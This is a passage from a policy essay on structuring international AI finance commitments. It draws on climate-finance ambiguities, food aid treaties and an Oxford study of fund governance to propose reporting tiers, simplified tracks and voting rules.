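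Skounti and Erzini Vernoit, who work at a Moroccan climate think tank, argue that unclear wording helped negotiators agree on the $100 billion and then damaged trust for years. They list five "toxic ambiguities": whether the money was additional, who owed how much, how to balance cutting emissions against adaptation, how much should be grants, and which institutions should handle it. The model text covers additionality and shares, and it values loans properly but sets no minimum for grants. It also doesn't specify the balance between uses such as computing and training, or which institutions to use. Recipients may want to settle these points before signing.

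### A two-tier report and a simplified track

Skounti and Erzini Vernoit propose setting a target for public money inside a wider target that includes private investment, which would make strict counting easier to accept. An AI commitment could use the same structure. For the $10 billion package, the inner total would be $1.4 billion. The outer total would be $8.4 billion: the data centres and loans in full, the grants, and the $400 million of credits that recipients used at market prices. Adding the two totals would count the $1.4 billion twice, because the outer total already includes it.

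Ministers would quote the larger total, and newspapers would often repeat it. But only the inner total would have a target, and a provider that wanted recognition for a useful loan or data centre could report it in the larger one.

For small recipients, the main problem is paperwork. Suppose an island state has 40 AI projects, most of them worth less than $1 million, and its officials spend three days a year documenting each one, or 120 working days in total. Under a simplified track, the provider would fill in a one-page entry using the default values, and the recipient would only confirm what had arrived. If confirming took half a day per project, the officials' work would fall to 20 days a year.

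Providers would soon start splitting large projects to qualify for the simplified track. Limiting the track's share of a commitment would contain this. Food aid again offers a precedent, since the 1999 treaty capped milk powder, sugar and seed together at 15% of a member's commitment. A 5% limit for the simplified track would allow $70 million out of $1.4 billion, enough for many small projects.

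A capped share can also keep the list of eligible activities up to date. AI changes a lot between diplomatic meetings, and a list written in 2024 would have covered little about teams of AI agents. The 1999 treaty allowed up to 5% of each commitment to go to traditional foods outside the main categories, with no single product above 3%. An AI commitment could similarly let providers spend 5% on activities not yet on the list, and the parties would decide each year which of those activities to add.

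How the parties decide matters as much as how often they do. The 2012 food treaty sensibly keeps its list of eligible products in rules that the parties can amend without a new treaty. But they amend those rules by consensus, so one objection can block a change. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, instead requires support from countries representing 60% of contributions and 60% of members, according to Velasco and colleagues. Under that rule, a country that paid half the money could still block any decision alone. Requiring a majority of providers and a majority of recipients would avoid both vetoes.

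### Oxford's five principles, with or without a treaty

Velasco and colleagues at Oxford asked how a fund for AI should work. They compared nine existing funds in health, climate, infrastructure and technology, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, and drew five principles from them. The table lists these principles beside the model text.

| Principle | Oxford's proposal | Model text | Possible without a treaty? |
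|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Independent review; no contributor with more than 20% of the votes | Joint appointment of the auditor | Yes, in a fund's charter |
| Predictable finance | Funding rounds of three to five years; a reserve covering 12 months of payments | Yearly shares and carry-over | Mostly, through binding contracts |
| Measuring outcomes | A few indicators that change with the evidence | Published outcomes that earn no credit | Yes |
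| Local ownership | National plans that outside money speeds up | Project identifiers from the recipient | Yes |
| Integrity | Real-time accounts, random audits, protection for whistleblowers | Audit and penalties | Yes, except penalties on governments |

An AI fund would need both Oxford's principles, which cover how a fund should spend money, and the model text, which covers what its donors may claim. A fund could follow all five principles while its donors counted their loans to it at face value, or it could keep perfect accounts and still choose bad projects.

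They conflict in places. A fund that pays out $1 billion a year would have to keep another $1 billion in reserve, which donors could not count until it reached recipients. Oxford also suggests a 25% limit for any one supplier of computing power. A country that received all its computing power as credits from one company would exceed that limit, even if the credits were free.

The evidence for the principles is thin. Velasco and colleagues describe them as hypotheses that nobody has tested on AI, and their appendix complicates the case for shared control. It records "donor dominance" at the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and power imbalances at Gavi, yet they treat both as successes. The UN Technology Bank had balanced representation but raised only about $40 million a year. Balanced boards may make a fund fairer without making it more effective.

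The case for predictable income is stronger. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for climate projects, received a 2% share of the credits from a UN carbon market. When that market declined, the fund's income fell and it came to depend on voluntary pledges. Income from a levy on AI revenue could fall in the same way if the industry had a few bad years, which is one reason to keep a reserve.

Much of this could start without a treaty. A government can publish the terms of its loans, count them at their grant equivalent, and say which aid it has cut. A company can bind itself by contract. Even if no provider acted, a group of recipients could issue project identifiers, refuse gifts they had not asked for, and publish their own record of what they received.

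Providers must agree on common prices and discount rates, but they don't need a treaty to do so, as the DAC's rules for aid show. Recipients have no vote on those rules, and they should have one on the equivalent rules for AI. Even pledges to pay over many years can be binding without a treaty, as the ones behind Gavi's bonds are.

Only an agreement between governments can assign each of them a share of the cost, add new payers as countries grow richer, and impose penalties for false claims. Finance ministries would fight these clauses hardest, so it makes sense to begin with the accounts and negotiate the shares after a few years of honest reporting.
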